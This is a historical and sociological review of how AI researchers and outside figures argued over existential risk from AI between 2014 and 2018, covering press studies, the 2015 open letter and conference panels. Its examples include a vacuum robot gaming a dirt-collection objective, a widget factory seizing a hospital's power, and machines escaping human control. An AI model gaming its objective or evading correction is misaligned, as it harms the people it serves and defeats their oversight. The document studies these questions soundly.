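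The complaint about qualifications matters more for some questions than for others. Brooks knew far better than Musk what a robot could do in 2017, so he was the better person to ask whether existing machines were dangerous. Experience of building AI is less useful for predicting when machines will reach a given ability. Armstrong and Sotala had found that experts predicted human-level AI no better than other people, and Metz reports that two weeks before DeepMind unveiled a machine that could beat professional Go players, LeCun thought such a machine was unlikely to exist. Anyone can check an argument about whether a system that maximises widgets will leave any power for the hospital, because that is a matter of reasoning.

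The most public quarrel of the period was between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, neither of whom did AI research. On 19 November 2014, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in Palo Alto with LeCun and another leading researcher from Facebook's laboratory. They tried to talk Musk out of his fears and failed. A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask which top AI researchers could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. In July 2017, in a live video from his backyard, Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" and said he did not understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". Musk, whose own qualifications had been questioned, was making the same complaint about a man who employed some of the best deep learning researchers in the world.

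Practitioners had a similar argument with Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster, at a conference that Amazon held in Palm Springs in March 2018. Harris argued that an arms race in AI might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks answered, and he implied that nobody could prove the claim right or wrong. Etzioni then came up from the audience and criticised Harris for three minutes. He called the case for worrying now a fringe argument and said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers. As Metz reports them, neither reply addressed Harris's point about how long safety work takes compared with AI development.

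### Fear, regulation and another AI winter

The best collection of replies from practitioners came after Musk's speech to the governors, when Discover magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* printed answers from four AI researchers and from Martin Ford, who had written a book about robots and jobs. None of the five objected that Musk was unqualified, but most objected to his priorities and disagreed about what the right ones were.

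Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, called Musk's remarks alarmist. Most of the 300 researchers he had recently surveyed expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years, so he thought the problem did not need immediate attention. He also said he was not too worried about superintelligence, because "a healthy research community" was working on the safeguards and would probably have them ready in time. This second reason conflicts somewhat with the first, because it relies on other people already giving the problem attention, and their work needed money and recruits.

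Etzioni's answer has a similar tension. He called Musk's "obsession" with the existential threat a distraction from the issues of jobs and weapons, but also asked for research on "AI guardians", systems that would monitor other AI systems to help ensure that they obey human laws and values. Much of the research that AI safety advocates wanted would fit that description. Etzioni seems to have objected more to how Musk advertised the work than to the work itself.

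The researchers also disagreed about regulation. Etzioni said that AI needed it "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Ford thought that restricting AI would let China get ahead, and the think tank ITIF had already called the alarmists Luddites. Walsh agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating AI immediately, but wanted them to begin with what he called stupid AI, such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. He also expected to be very worried if nobody had broken up some of the technology giants within twenty years. A shared wish to avoid regulation therefore doesn't explain why practitioners disliked Musk's speech.

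Raja Chatila, who chaired an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, said the greater immediate risk came from the pursuit of growth and shareholder value. Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, said that "machine values are human values" and asked for more diversity among AI developers. Her answer assumes that designers will succeed in giving machines the values they intend, and Russell thought they might not.

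An older fear about money lay behind the complaint about frightening people. AI has been through several "winters", in which interest and funding collapsed after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. One began in 1987. *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a talk by the sociologist of technology Galanos, connects this history with scepticism about the warnings. Researchers in symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules and logic, remembered the winters and often criticised talk of existential risk. They also looked down on neural networks as advanced statistics. This may well explain why some older critics were sceptical, but it does not explain the scepticism of LeCun or Ng, who worked on neural networks and had more to gain from the boom than almost anyone.

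An AI winter could have followed if frightened governments had restricted research, or if exaggerated claims about AI's growing power had led to disappointment. Neither happened in these years. In June 2018, Metz reported that the Chinese government was prepared to spend billions on AI. The fear may still have been reasonable in 2014, but the warnings did not scare investors off.

### How well "boundary work" fits

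Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for arguments about who may speak for a science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, defined it as scientists' practice of attributing selected characteristics to science to separate it from activities they regard as non-science. One of his examples is John Tyndall, who lectured on science to Victorian audiences. Tyndall emphasised useful facts when distinguishing science from religion, and pure theory when distinguishing it from engineering. Gieryn did not accuse him of bad faith, since science involves both useful facts and pure theory.

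Gieryn expected boundary work when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, keep authority and resources from rivals, or protect its autonomy. The second case fits the AI dispute best. Etzioni sorted Musk's supporters by occupation, and Brooks implied that Harris's claim was untestable. Testability is the philosopher Karl Popper's criterion for telling science from non-science, but it was a risky one for Brooks to use because nobody in 2018 could test his own estimate that malevolent AI was centuries away.

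Protection of autonomy fits only in part. Etzioni's remark about the Pacific is a good example of it, but Walsh invited government involvement. Gieryn also described scientists who blame outsiders to escape responsibility for the consequences of their work, whereas Walsh and Chatila wanted more attention on the harm that their own field and its funders were doing. Expansion does not fit at all, because if anyone was moving into a new field, it was the physicists and entrepreneurs.

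Another of Gieryn's examples is a closer parallel. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued against secrecy rules for universities. It described university research as too basic to be of much military use to the Soviet Union, but also as essential to American technology. Critics of the AI warnings likewise described AI as powerful when they discussed its benefits and weak when they discussed its dangers. Zuckerberg said that panic could deprive people of self-driving cars and better health care. Etzioni told Discover that AI could save many lives, but told the audience in Palm Springs that it was too limited to worry about. These claims can both be true while AI stays limited, because a car does not need general intelligence to brake in time, but the warnings were about what would happen when AI was no longer limited.

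The term is seriously limited as a criticism of practitioners, because it describes what a statement does for a profession, not whether the statement is false. Musk had in fact done no AI research. Some of the people who defended the boundary were also outside the profession, including Howard, a Notre Dame philosopher who replied to Musk on his blog. His post, *Apocalyptomania*, opens with "Elon Musk is wrong" and complains that people rarely spell out the argument for AI risk in detail. It then summarises that argument as a story in which very clever machines decide to keep humans as pets or exterminate them. Bostrom and Russell had spelled out a different argument that involved no such decision, but Howard's version is close to what a reader of the headlines would have picked up.

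### What the newspapers printed

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) was the most careful test of whether press coverage was as frightening as practitioners said. Horvitz was the Microsoft researcher who had said in January 2015 that he did not believe AI presented any great risks. Fast and Horvitz searched every New York Times article from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than 3 million in all, and extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic on a five-point scale and ticked any hopes or fears it mentioned from a list.

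Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, the newspaper published roughly two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones, and this did not change after Musk and Hawking joined the debate. Its coverage overall was therefore not alarmist. But the number of pessimistic articles grew along with the number of optimistic ones, so a practitioner who noticed far more frightening stories than before was correct.

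The share of articles about AI that mentioned a fear of losing control of it also grew, more than tripling between the 1980s and the most recent years. But the workers found only 231 such mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a mention if only one worker out of three had ticked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, the military use of AI, about 19% of the paragraphs it picked out were mistakes. At the same rate, some 44 of the 231 mentions would be wrong. They then trained a program to recognise the fear of losing control in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 and found a similar rise. This makes the recent trend more believable but cannot confirm the comparison with the 1980s.

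Computer scientists' worries about AI were in the newspaper before famous outsiders gave their warnings, which suggests that celebrities did not simply create the fear. One of the articles that Fast and Horvitz quote is from 2009, five years before Musk's remark about demons. It describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Those scientists had met at Asilomar in California, as part of a study that Horvitz co-chaired.

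The New York Times is also unusually sober, and the study does not cover the tabloids and websites most likely to illustrate AI stories with a picture of the Terminator. A count of optimistic articles would miss distortions like the BBC's, which turned Hawking's "could" into a plain statement.

### What people tweeted, and what reached governments

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, studied Twitter from 2007 to 2018 and found a much sharper turning point. They found that users mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, and that this image became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They attributed it to public statements by experts, not to any actual disaster. Their analysis used a theory called the social amplification of risk, in which people and institutions make a danger seem larger or smaller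 as they pass on signals about it, and the reactions can have further effects, such as demands for new rules.

Musk's demon remark and Hawking's BBC interview both date from that quarter, so the timing supports the view that famous people gave AI risk its public image. But timing alone cannot establish this, because Bostrom's book had come out only a few months earlier and deep learning was already booming. Separating these causes would require tracing who passed what on to whom. Also, neither Musk nor Hawking was an "expert" on AI in the sense that Brooks had in mind.

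The two studies are compatible. Fast and Horvitz counted all the hopes and fears about AI in one newspaper and usually found more hope than fear. Neri and Cozman looked at which danger people had in mind when they thought about AI's risks. Both sets of results would fit a public that is optimistic about AI in general but thinks of extinction when someone mentions the risks. That would also explain why researchers who worried about biased algorithms felt that nobody was listening.

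A third group compared experts with everyone else, but it was hard to decide who the experts were. The first version of the work, *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017), used as its experts 30 "AI influencers" from a list that a team at IBM had drawn up. The list included Etzioni, but also Martin Ford and Elon Musk. The influencers' tweets came out 38% more negative than those of ordinary users who tweeted about AI.

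Later that year, in *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017) replaced the list with 9,851 accounts. Starting from the accounts that 100 experts followed, they kept those whose profiles contained words such as "machinelearning" or "researcher" and no words connected with politics, business or the news. About half of the accounts they kept did not fit any of their categories of student, academic or industry professional. They compared all 9,851 with some 33,000 other users who had tweeted about AI in February 2017. The new definition of an expert reversed one of their results, because the influencers' tweets had spread less widely than other people's, while the new experts' tweets spread more widely. As before, the experts were more negative than the other users.

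That finding is weaker than it seems because the researchers used LIWC, a program that scores a text by counting words from fixed lists, such as words for positive and negative emotions.

| Group | Positive score | Negative score | Positive divided by negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.25 | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| Other users | 0.82 | 0.248 | 3.3 |

The experts used more than twice as much negative language as other users and about four times as much positive language, so their ratio of positive to negative words was higher. These scores do not support the conclusion in *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2018) that the lay public tended to be more positive about AI than experts were. They fit better with the simpler explanation that the experts' tweets contained more emotional words of every kind.

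A word count does not measure what anyone thinks about existential risk, since a researcher who tweeted that the fear of killer robots was stupid would probably score as very negative. The experts wrote most about technical work and conferences, while the other users focused on the effects of automation on the future. The 2018 paper is more useful as an example of what some practitioners felt. In it, Manikonda and Kambhampati, who was an AI researcher himself, complained that "a few people with outsized megaphones" dominated media coverage.

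*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) studies the complaint about unqualified speakers. Galanos calls people such as Hawking and Musk "expanding experts" because they had earned their authority in one field and used it in another where their knowledge was questionable. The paper lists their press statements from 2014 to 2018 in chronological order and traces their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos notes an "overall absence of experts" in the debate and recommends that governments bring AI experts into policymaking.

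Policy documents are better evidence of influence than tweets, since somebody had to decide what to put in them. But a politician may mention Hawking for decoration, after deciding what to recommend on other grounds. Experts were also present in the debate, though they got less attention. Russell had co-written the first of Hawking's warnings, and Walsh, Etzioni and Brooks had all replied to Musk in public.

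None of these studies could detect what practitioners privately thought, because newspapers, tweets and policy papers contain only what people chose to publish. For example, two of Facebook's leading researchers argued with Musk about AI risk at the dinner at Zuckerberg's house, and no newspaper reported it until Metz did more than three years later. A researcher who agreed with Russell but was afraid of sounding like Musk would have tweeted about conferences instead, and would look the same in the data as one who had never thought about AI risk.

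### Did the warnings distract anyone?

In 2017, Calo thought the strongest argument against dwelling on killer machines was that it drew attention away from urgent questions AI already raised about privacy, jobs and unfair decisions. Putting so much energy into a "quixotic" threat risked what the information scientist Solon Barocas called an AI policy winter. Calo quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that the problem was that computers were too stupid and had already taken over the world, not that they would get too smart and do so. After Musk's speech, Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* quoted Calo, who found it interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing people "when a person died in a car he built that was self-driving".

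The remark about the car is a fair criticism of Musk, who was directly responsible for one present danger but preferred to talk about a future one. It proves little about AI risk in general. Calo accepted that any risk to humanity deserved "some thought and debate" and objected only to too much of it. He did not say how much would be too much, and his own paper spends about four of its 37 pages on the subject.

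The charge of distraction holds only if attention is a fixed quantity. Suppose funders spend 90 units on AI's present harms and 10 on its future dangers. If they move 20 units to future dangers, the work on present harms falls to 70, and the critics are right. But if a new donor who cares only about extinction adds 20 units, the work on present harms still gets 90, though its share drops from 90% to 75%, which may feel like neglect. Musk's $10 million for safety research looks more like the second case, because there is no sign that he would otherwise have given it to the study of biased algorithms. Space on newspaper front pages and time in parliamentary hearings are closer to fixed, as in the first case.

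*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics have to show both that talk of existential risk produced some effect, such as hype, and that this effect drew effort away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the recent hype, which is that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, increased interest and investment in AI, and worries about extinction followed. It acknowledges that very abstract talk about future systems could distract people if the speakers also played down the harm AI was already doing.

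Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge directly. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. One group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introductory text. Other groups saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style differences would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated the likelihood and impact of those harms.

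On the whole, people who had just read about extinction did not care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, as they should have if such warnings distracted the public from immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their rating for immediate harms by 0.18. Every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

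One result did point towards distraction, in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and about three of those would look significant at the usual threshold even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. The evidence is therefore good, though not perfect, that a few headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms.

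This differs considerably from what Calo and Etzioni were worried about. The participants were members of the public in the United States and Britain, ten years after the first warnings, and most had presumably already heard a lot about AI. They could also give every danger a high rating, whereas a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes between individuals and institutions. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

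Calo made a different charge in *Nature* in 2016 with the researcher Kate Crawford, writing that fears about the future were "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". Nobody has tested this with an experiment, but the available evidence does not suggest that researchers became preoccupied with extinction. Ananya Karanam read thousands of answers to a recent survey of AI researchers and reports that existential risk was not among their ten most common concerns. However, experts from several disciplines said in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* that it crowds out other subjects. One gave a plausible reason, saying that Bostrom's and Tegmark's books are full of wonderful stories, which make their subject easy to talk about but don't show that it is where the greatest risk lies.

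In 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics could no longer say that the warnings came only from outsiders, but some still called them a distraction. The editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises. Calo, who had objected in 2017 that the people giving the warnings had never worked in AI, later wrote in the magazine Undark that treating AI as an existential threat "only elevates the status of the people closest to AI".

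## Joint statements and conference panels

Calo had closer ties to the people he criticised than his complaints suggest. In January 2015 he gave the opening talk at a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and signed the open letter that came out of it. Etzioni signed it too, about a month after comparing AI to a calculator. Joint statements and panels are useful evidence because practitioners were speaking in front of colleagues who could recognise unsound claims. But organisers choose whom to invite, and a text that hundreds of people sign usually contains little that they would object to.

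AI researchers had discussed AI risk before the famous warnings. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, ran a study in 2008 and 2009 that brought computer scientists to Asilomar. One of its subgroups, quoted in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", but also a shared sense that more research on keeping complex systems predictable would be valuable.

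In August 2013, nine months before Hawking's article in The Independent, Russell chaired a panel called "What If We Succeed?" at IJCAI, another of the field's big conferences. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) lists the speakers, who included a recent president of the AAAI, the developer of Google's driverless car and a researcher from Bostrom's institute. Bryson remembered about 45 minutes of discussion as "intense but cordial". Researchers were discussing the subject without prompting from Musk, although few people outside the hall would have heard of the panel.

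### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held the Puerto Rico conference from 2 to 5 January 2015. Nine of the eleven people on its scientific organising committee worked in AI, including Russell, Horvitz and the three founders of DeepMind. The other two were Tegmark and an economist. The organisers kept journalists out and promised to share nobody's statements without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They did not make the event public until it was over, according to a LessWrong post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*. This secrecy was sensible for researchers who feared appearing in a story about killer robots, but it kept most of the argument out of the public record, which includes only the programme and some slides.

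One three-hour session dealt with superintelligence. The others covered jobs, law and ethics, and how and when anyone might create human-level AI. All three speakers on human-level AI were practitioners. In the session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", three of the four speakers were outsiders: Bostrom, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped pay for the conference. The fourth was Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI study.

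One of the most alarming talks on record from the meeting came from a practitioner, so the division was less neat than that suggests. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), said there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of those present. He expected such machines not to be under human control, and warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

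Conn (2015), in *2015: An Amazing Year in Review*, writes that about 80 people attended, and that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference but "essentially everyone had signed" the letter by the end. Conn worked for the Future of Life Institute and was describing the institute's own success. The guests were not a typical group, since they had agreed to spend four days on the subject, and the names under the group photograph do not include LeCun, Ng or Brooks.

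The letter became public on 11 January with just over 70 signatures, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Most of the text is about AI's progress. The signatories wrote that its potential benefits were huge, and that the end of disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". They wanted researchers to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Their closest reference to danger was the phrase "potential pitfalls". They did not use the words "risk", "superintelligence" or "extinction", or ask for regulation or a slower pace.

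News editors added drama that the open letter lacked. Statt's (2015) story for the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, opened with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he added that it was decades away. Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* attributed to the signatories a warning they had not written. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* has a similar headline, but the article correctly explains that nobody was calling for a ban.

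Some of the coverage was accurate, such as the 12 January 2015 headline *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus*. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter "remarkably even-handed" and attacked CNET and the BBC for their headlines.

Press coverage distorted the story as much through its choice of names as through its verbs. ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* quotes the letter fairly but leads with Hawking and then Musk. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter* (2015), as printed in the AAAI's AI Magazine, lists the earliest signatories in order, with Musk 37th and Hawking 46th. Nearly everyone above them worked in AI, including Etzioni and the three researchers who had done the most to develop deep learning, LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton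 and Yoshua Bengio. The letter was mainly a statement by the profession, but a reader of the headlines would have taken it for another celebrity warning.

### What a signature committed people to

Signatories of the letter agreed to roughly these claims:

1. AI research is making steady progress, and its effect on society will probably grow.
2. Research on making AI robust and beneficial is important and timely.
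3. Researchers can already pursue concrete directions in this work.

None of these claims implies that AI might kill everyone. Someone who thought superintelligence impossible could sign because they wanted safer driverless cars. But signing did commit people to the third claim, which conflicts with Ng's view that there was nothing productive to do. Ng and Brooks are not among the names that AI Magazine printed.

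The letter came with a research agenda, which Russell and colleagues wrote with help from people at the conference. They divided the technical work into four problems:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity means making sure that the specification is what people actually wanted.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping a person able to correct the system once it is running.

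"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates a validity failure with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Suppose there are 50 grams of dirt on the floor. A robot that cleans the floor once scores 50. A robot that then empties its bin onto the carpet and cleans up the same dirt ten more times scores 550, though the floor is no cleaner. The designers could prove that their robot collects as much dirt as possible, but it would still be useless, because they should have specified a clean floor. The widget factory example has the same problem, but this one involves a household product of the kind Brooks's company sold.

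The agenda applies the same four headings to systems in the distant future that are far more capable than people, and there it discusses the dangers that the letter leaves out. Russell and colleagues proposed research on designs that would let people switch such systems off. They also suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do, and cited a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. Ng's claim not to know how to work on the problem is therefore a little surprising, since he had helped invent one of the methods that safety advocates hoped to use, even if he never meant it for a superintelligence.

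Russell and colleagues wrote that the probability of human-level AI needed to be "merely nonnegligible" to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. They did not argue that human-level AI was near or even likely.

But an insurer pays out if the house burns down, whereas research might fail. If the same premium bought only a 10% chance of preventing the fire, it would save an expected $30 and be a bad deal. So a low probability of disaster justifies the work only if the work also has a fair chance of succeeding. The letter's claim about concrete research directions implied that the work had such a chance, which Ng doubted.

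Other signatories made clear that they did not side with Musk. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, published in March 2015, Bengio worried that "crazy people" who believed "claims of extreme danger to humanity" might attack AI researchers. Dileep George, who had been in Puerto Rico and whose AI company had received money from Musk, said that researchers had a duty to teach the public the difference between Hollywood and reality. Both men had signed the letter two months earlier. Signing it was consistent with these views, so their signatures do not show that they accepted existential risk.

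The total number of signatures means even less, because the signatories included artists, filmmakers and students. It was nearly 7,000 by the time AI Magazine printed the letter and later passed 11,000. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), from its AI institute, called the letter "rather modest" and noted that anyone could sign it online. The names at the top are better evidence, though mainly of respectability. By January 2015 the heads of several leading laboratories were willing to sign a request for AI safety research alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

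### Two presidents of the AAAI reply

Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president, and Horvitz, a former president, were the second and third signatories of the letter. Later that month, during the AAAI's winter meeting in Texas, they gave their own position in a blog post, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015). They opened with the ways AI was already helping people and described new anxieties as a natural response to new technology. Russell presented a more worried view at the meeting, where he spoke to about 500 people about the long-term future of AI.

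A fuller version appeared that October in the computing profession's main magazine. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, noted that the prominent people who feared for humanity's survival were "mostly from outside of computer science". This was accurate, and unlike Brooks, they did not use it as an argument. They objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion on technical grounds, writing that such a process "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning.

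Computational complexity is the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. A machine that plans by checking every combination of yes-or-no decisions would have to check about a million combinations (2²⁰) for 20 decisions and about a trillion for 40. If the machine redesigns itself to run a thousand times faster, it can handle only ten more decisions, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Another redesign of the same size adds another ten. Its speed would grow exponentially while its ability to plan grew at a steady rate, much as Chollet later predicted for self-improving systems in general.

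This argument is better than most in the popular essays, but it proves less than it seems to. It applies to problems where no method is better than checking every possibility, and capable systems, like people, mostly rely on good guesses. No computer can check every possible game of Go, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players two years later. The limits also apply to human brains, so they cannot show that machines will stop near the human level. Dietterich and Horvitz admitted that nobody had done formal work on the question and that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies".

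In his essay *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), Dietterich objected to the comparison with nuclear chain reactions. He joked that people talked as if researchers were handling "Smartonium", which would blow up if they piled enough of it in one place.

Dietterich and Horvitz asked their colleagues to concentrate on five nearer-term risks: bugs in AI software, cyberattacks, systems that carry out instructions too literally, confusion when control passes between a machine and a person, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. As an example of such confusion, they described an autopilot handing over to a pilot who had not been paying attention.

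Dietterich and Horvitz called literal-mindedness the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, after the same story that Wiener had used in 1960. For example, someone tells a driverless car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it sets off at 125 miles an hour past the pedestrians. They wrote that many of the stories about superintelligences out of control "are variations on this theme". That comes close to conceding Russell's main point, since a car that optimises for speed and ignores pedestrians fails in the same way as a factory that optimises for widgets and ignores the hospital. They thought that designers should build systems that work out what people intend and stop to "ask for directions" when unsure. Brooks later assumed that a clever machine would do something like this by itself, without designers having to build it in.

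They thought people were unlikely to lose control of machine intelligence and gave that danger a lower priority than the five nearer risks, but they still wanted computer scientists to keep studying it, even if the risks seemed "very small and far in the future". This is hard to reconcile with Horvitz's reassuring remark in The Week. He had probably said much the same to everyone, and a reporter could use it to support either a reassuring or a worrying headline.

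### Alexander's list of worried researchers

Horvitz's case was one reason Scott Alexander thought the press had misunderstood the dispute. He had noticed a series of articles claiming that real AI researchers were not worried, most of which quoted the same few people. In May 2015 he responded with a list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Alexander, 2015). He included only prestigious researchers in AI or machine learning who had made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence or about its arrival in the near future.

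He found ten living researchers, along with Turing and Good. Besides Russell, Sutton and Omohundro, they included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had predicted human-level AI by the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. David McAllester, a Chicago professor whose work had influenced Deep Blue, called machines that design better versions of themselves an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He wrote that most academic computer scientists dismissed any talk of real success in AI.

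The list disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried. It doesn't show how many were, because Alexander looked only for people who met his criteria. Ten researchers would be 10% of an elite of 100 but 0.2% of a field of 5,000. His criteria also included people who expected superintelligence but didn't fear it. Hans Moravec, a robotics pioneer, thought machines would surpass people by 2050 and welcomed the prospect. The articles Alexander was answering were selective in the opposite direction, since they quoted only Ng and LeCun.

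Alexander made a stronger case when he reread the sceptics. He quoted LeCun saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures". LeCun compared this to the bioethics panels that met before genetic engineering was in wide use. Horvitz had told a radio interviewer that expecting an automated receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747, but that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander concluded that sceptics and believers held nearly the same position: a few bright people should begin preliminary work, and nobody should panic or ban AI research. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summarised this as agreement that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good.

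Alexander's description is fair to LeCun and Horvitz but not accurate for Brooks, who thought the worry itself was a waste of time. It also understates the remaining disagreement. "A few bright people" could mean five or five hundred, and Russell wanted the whole field to change its goal. Alexander acknowledged a serious disagreement about whether people could deal with the problem when it came or whether progress might then be too fast. He admitted to seeing less evidence than he would like that most researchers had understood the second possibility. Still, his list shows that people were wrong to divide the debate into experts and outsiders, since Sutton was more alarmed than many of the outsiders and Etzioni had signed the same letter as Musk.

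### Panels at the machine learning conferences

The deep learning researchers driving the boom were asked about AI risk on panels at two conferences in 2015. The July panel closed a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The best record of it is Cho (2015), *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015*. Kyunghyun Cho, one of the organisers, took his notes on the back of a paper he was supposed to review, and he warned that nearly all the quotations were paraphrases. Lawrence (2015), one of the panellists, wrote in *Digested Thoughts on the Panel on Future of Deep Learning* that he had lost track of the details, and he referred readers to Cho.

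According to Cho, Kevin Murphy of Google called the fear of AI a huge distraction from problems such as climate change and inequality, and said the oversold speculation needed to stop. LeCun and Bengio agreed. Neil Lawrence was more concerned about a few companies controlling most of the world's data. Hassabis, who had introduced Musk to AI, said he had since reassured him, and that Hawking was less worried after the two of them talked for three hours. If Musk was reassured, it did not last, as his speech to the governors two years later shows. Hassabis added that people should prepare for the future without fearing it.

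Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work on neural networks had put him on Alexander's list, suggested that very clever machines would mostly be interested in one another and would leave people alone. Cho took him to mean that there was nothing to worry about. Schmidhuber wrote in to deny this. He said he only hoped the machines' lack of interest would give people some protection, and added that people could train a childlike AI to be a soldier. His hope is weak in any case, because a machine can harm people without being interested in them, as the widget factory does when it takes the hospital's power.

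Cho himself asked the last question, which was what their companies would do if they built a truly thinking machine. Hassabis, LeCun and Murphy all replied that it would not happen in a single accident. LeCun concluded that there was no reason for concern, because many scientists would get there gradually and together. Hassabis agreed that it would be gradual but still wanted people to prepare. Their disagreement was over priorities, so better forecasts alone would not have settled it.

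The other panels took place in December at NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, where attendance had almost doubled in a year to nearly 4,000. Three academics, including Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, ran a symposium there on the social effects of machine learning, with help from the Future of Life Institute. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) gives an organiser's account. Ng, who had compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, repeated the comparison with Alpha Centauri in place of Mars. He then said that long-term safety research was not his cup of tea but that someone should be doing it.

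This second remark is a large concession from Ng, whom journalists were still quoting as the leading sceptic. It is consistent with what he had said that spring, but it answers the question his interview had left open of whether anybody else ought to bother. He had also changed his main argument, now saying that even the best forecasters could not see five years ahead, so longer predictions were useless. Shanahan replied that total uncertainty beyond five years cannot rule out human-level AI in twenty. Bensinger had made the same point against Brooks, and neither Ng nor Brooks seems to have had an answer.

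LeCun compared the road to human-level AI to crossing mountains in fog, where travellers can see a few peaks but do not know how many more are hidden. Legg thought that the press exaggerated the dangers of AI by describing them as imminent, while the research problems in AI safety got too little attention. He recommended specific work, such as making sure that people can interrupt a system and that its goals stay stable.

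The speakers also disagreed about whether people need to understand how a machine learning system reaches its decisions. LeCun thought that better learning methods would supply most of the benefits anyway, while Percy Liang of Stanford argued that researchers had to be able to explain their systems to the rest of the world. Arguments like this are better evidence that the subject had become respectable than signatures on a joint statement, because they show that researchers could disagree about its methods as they would about those of speech recognition.

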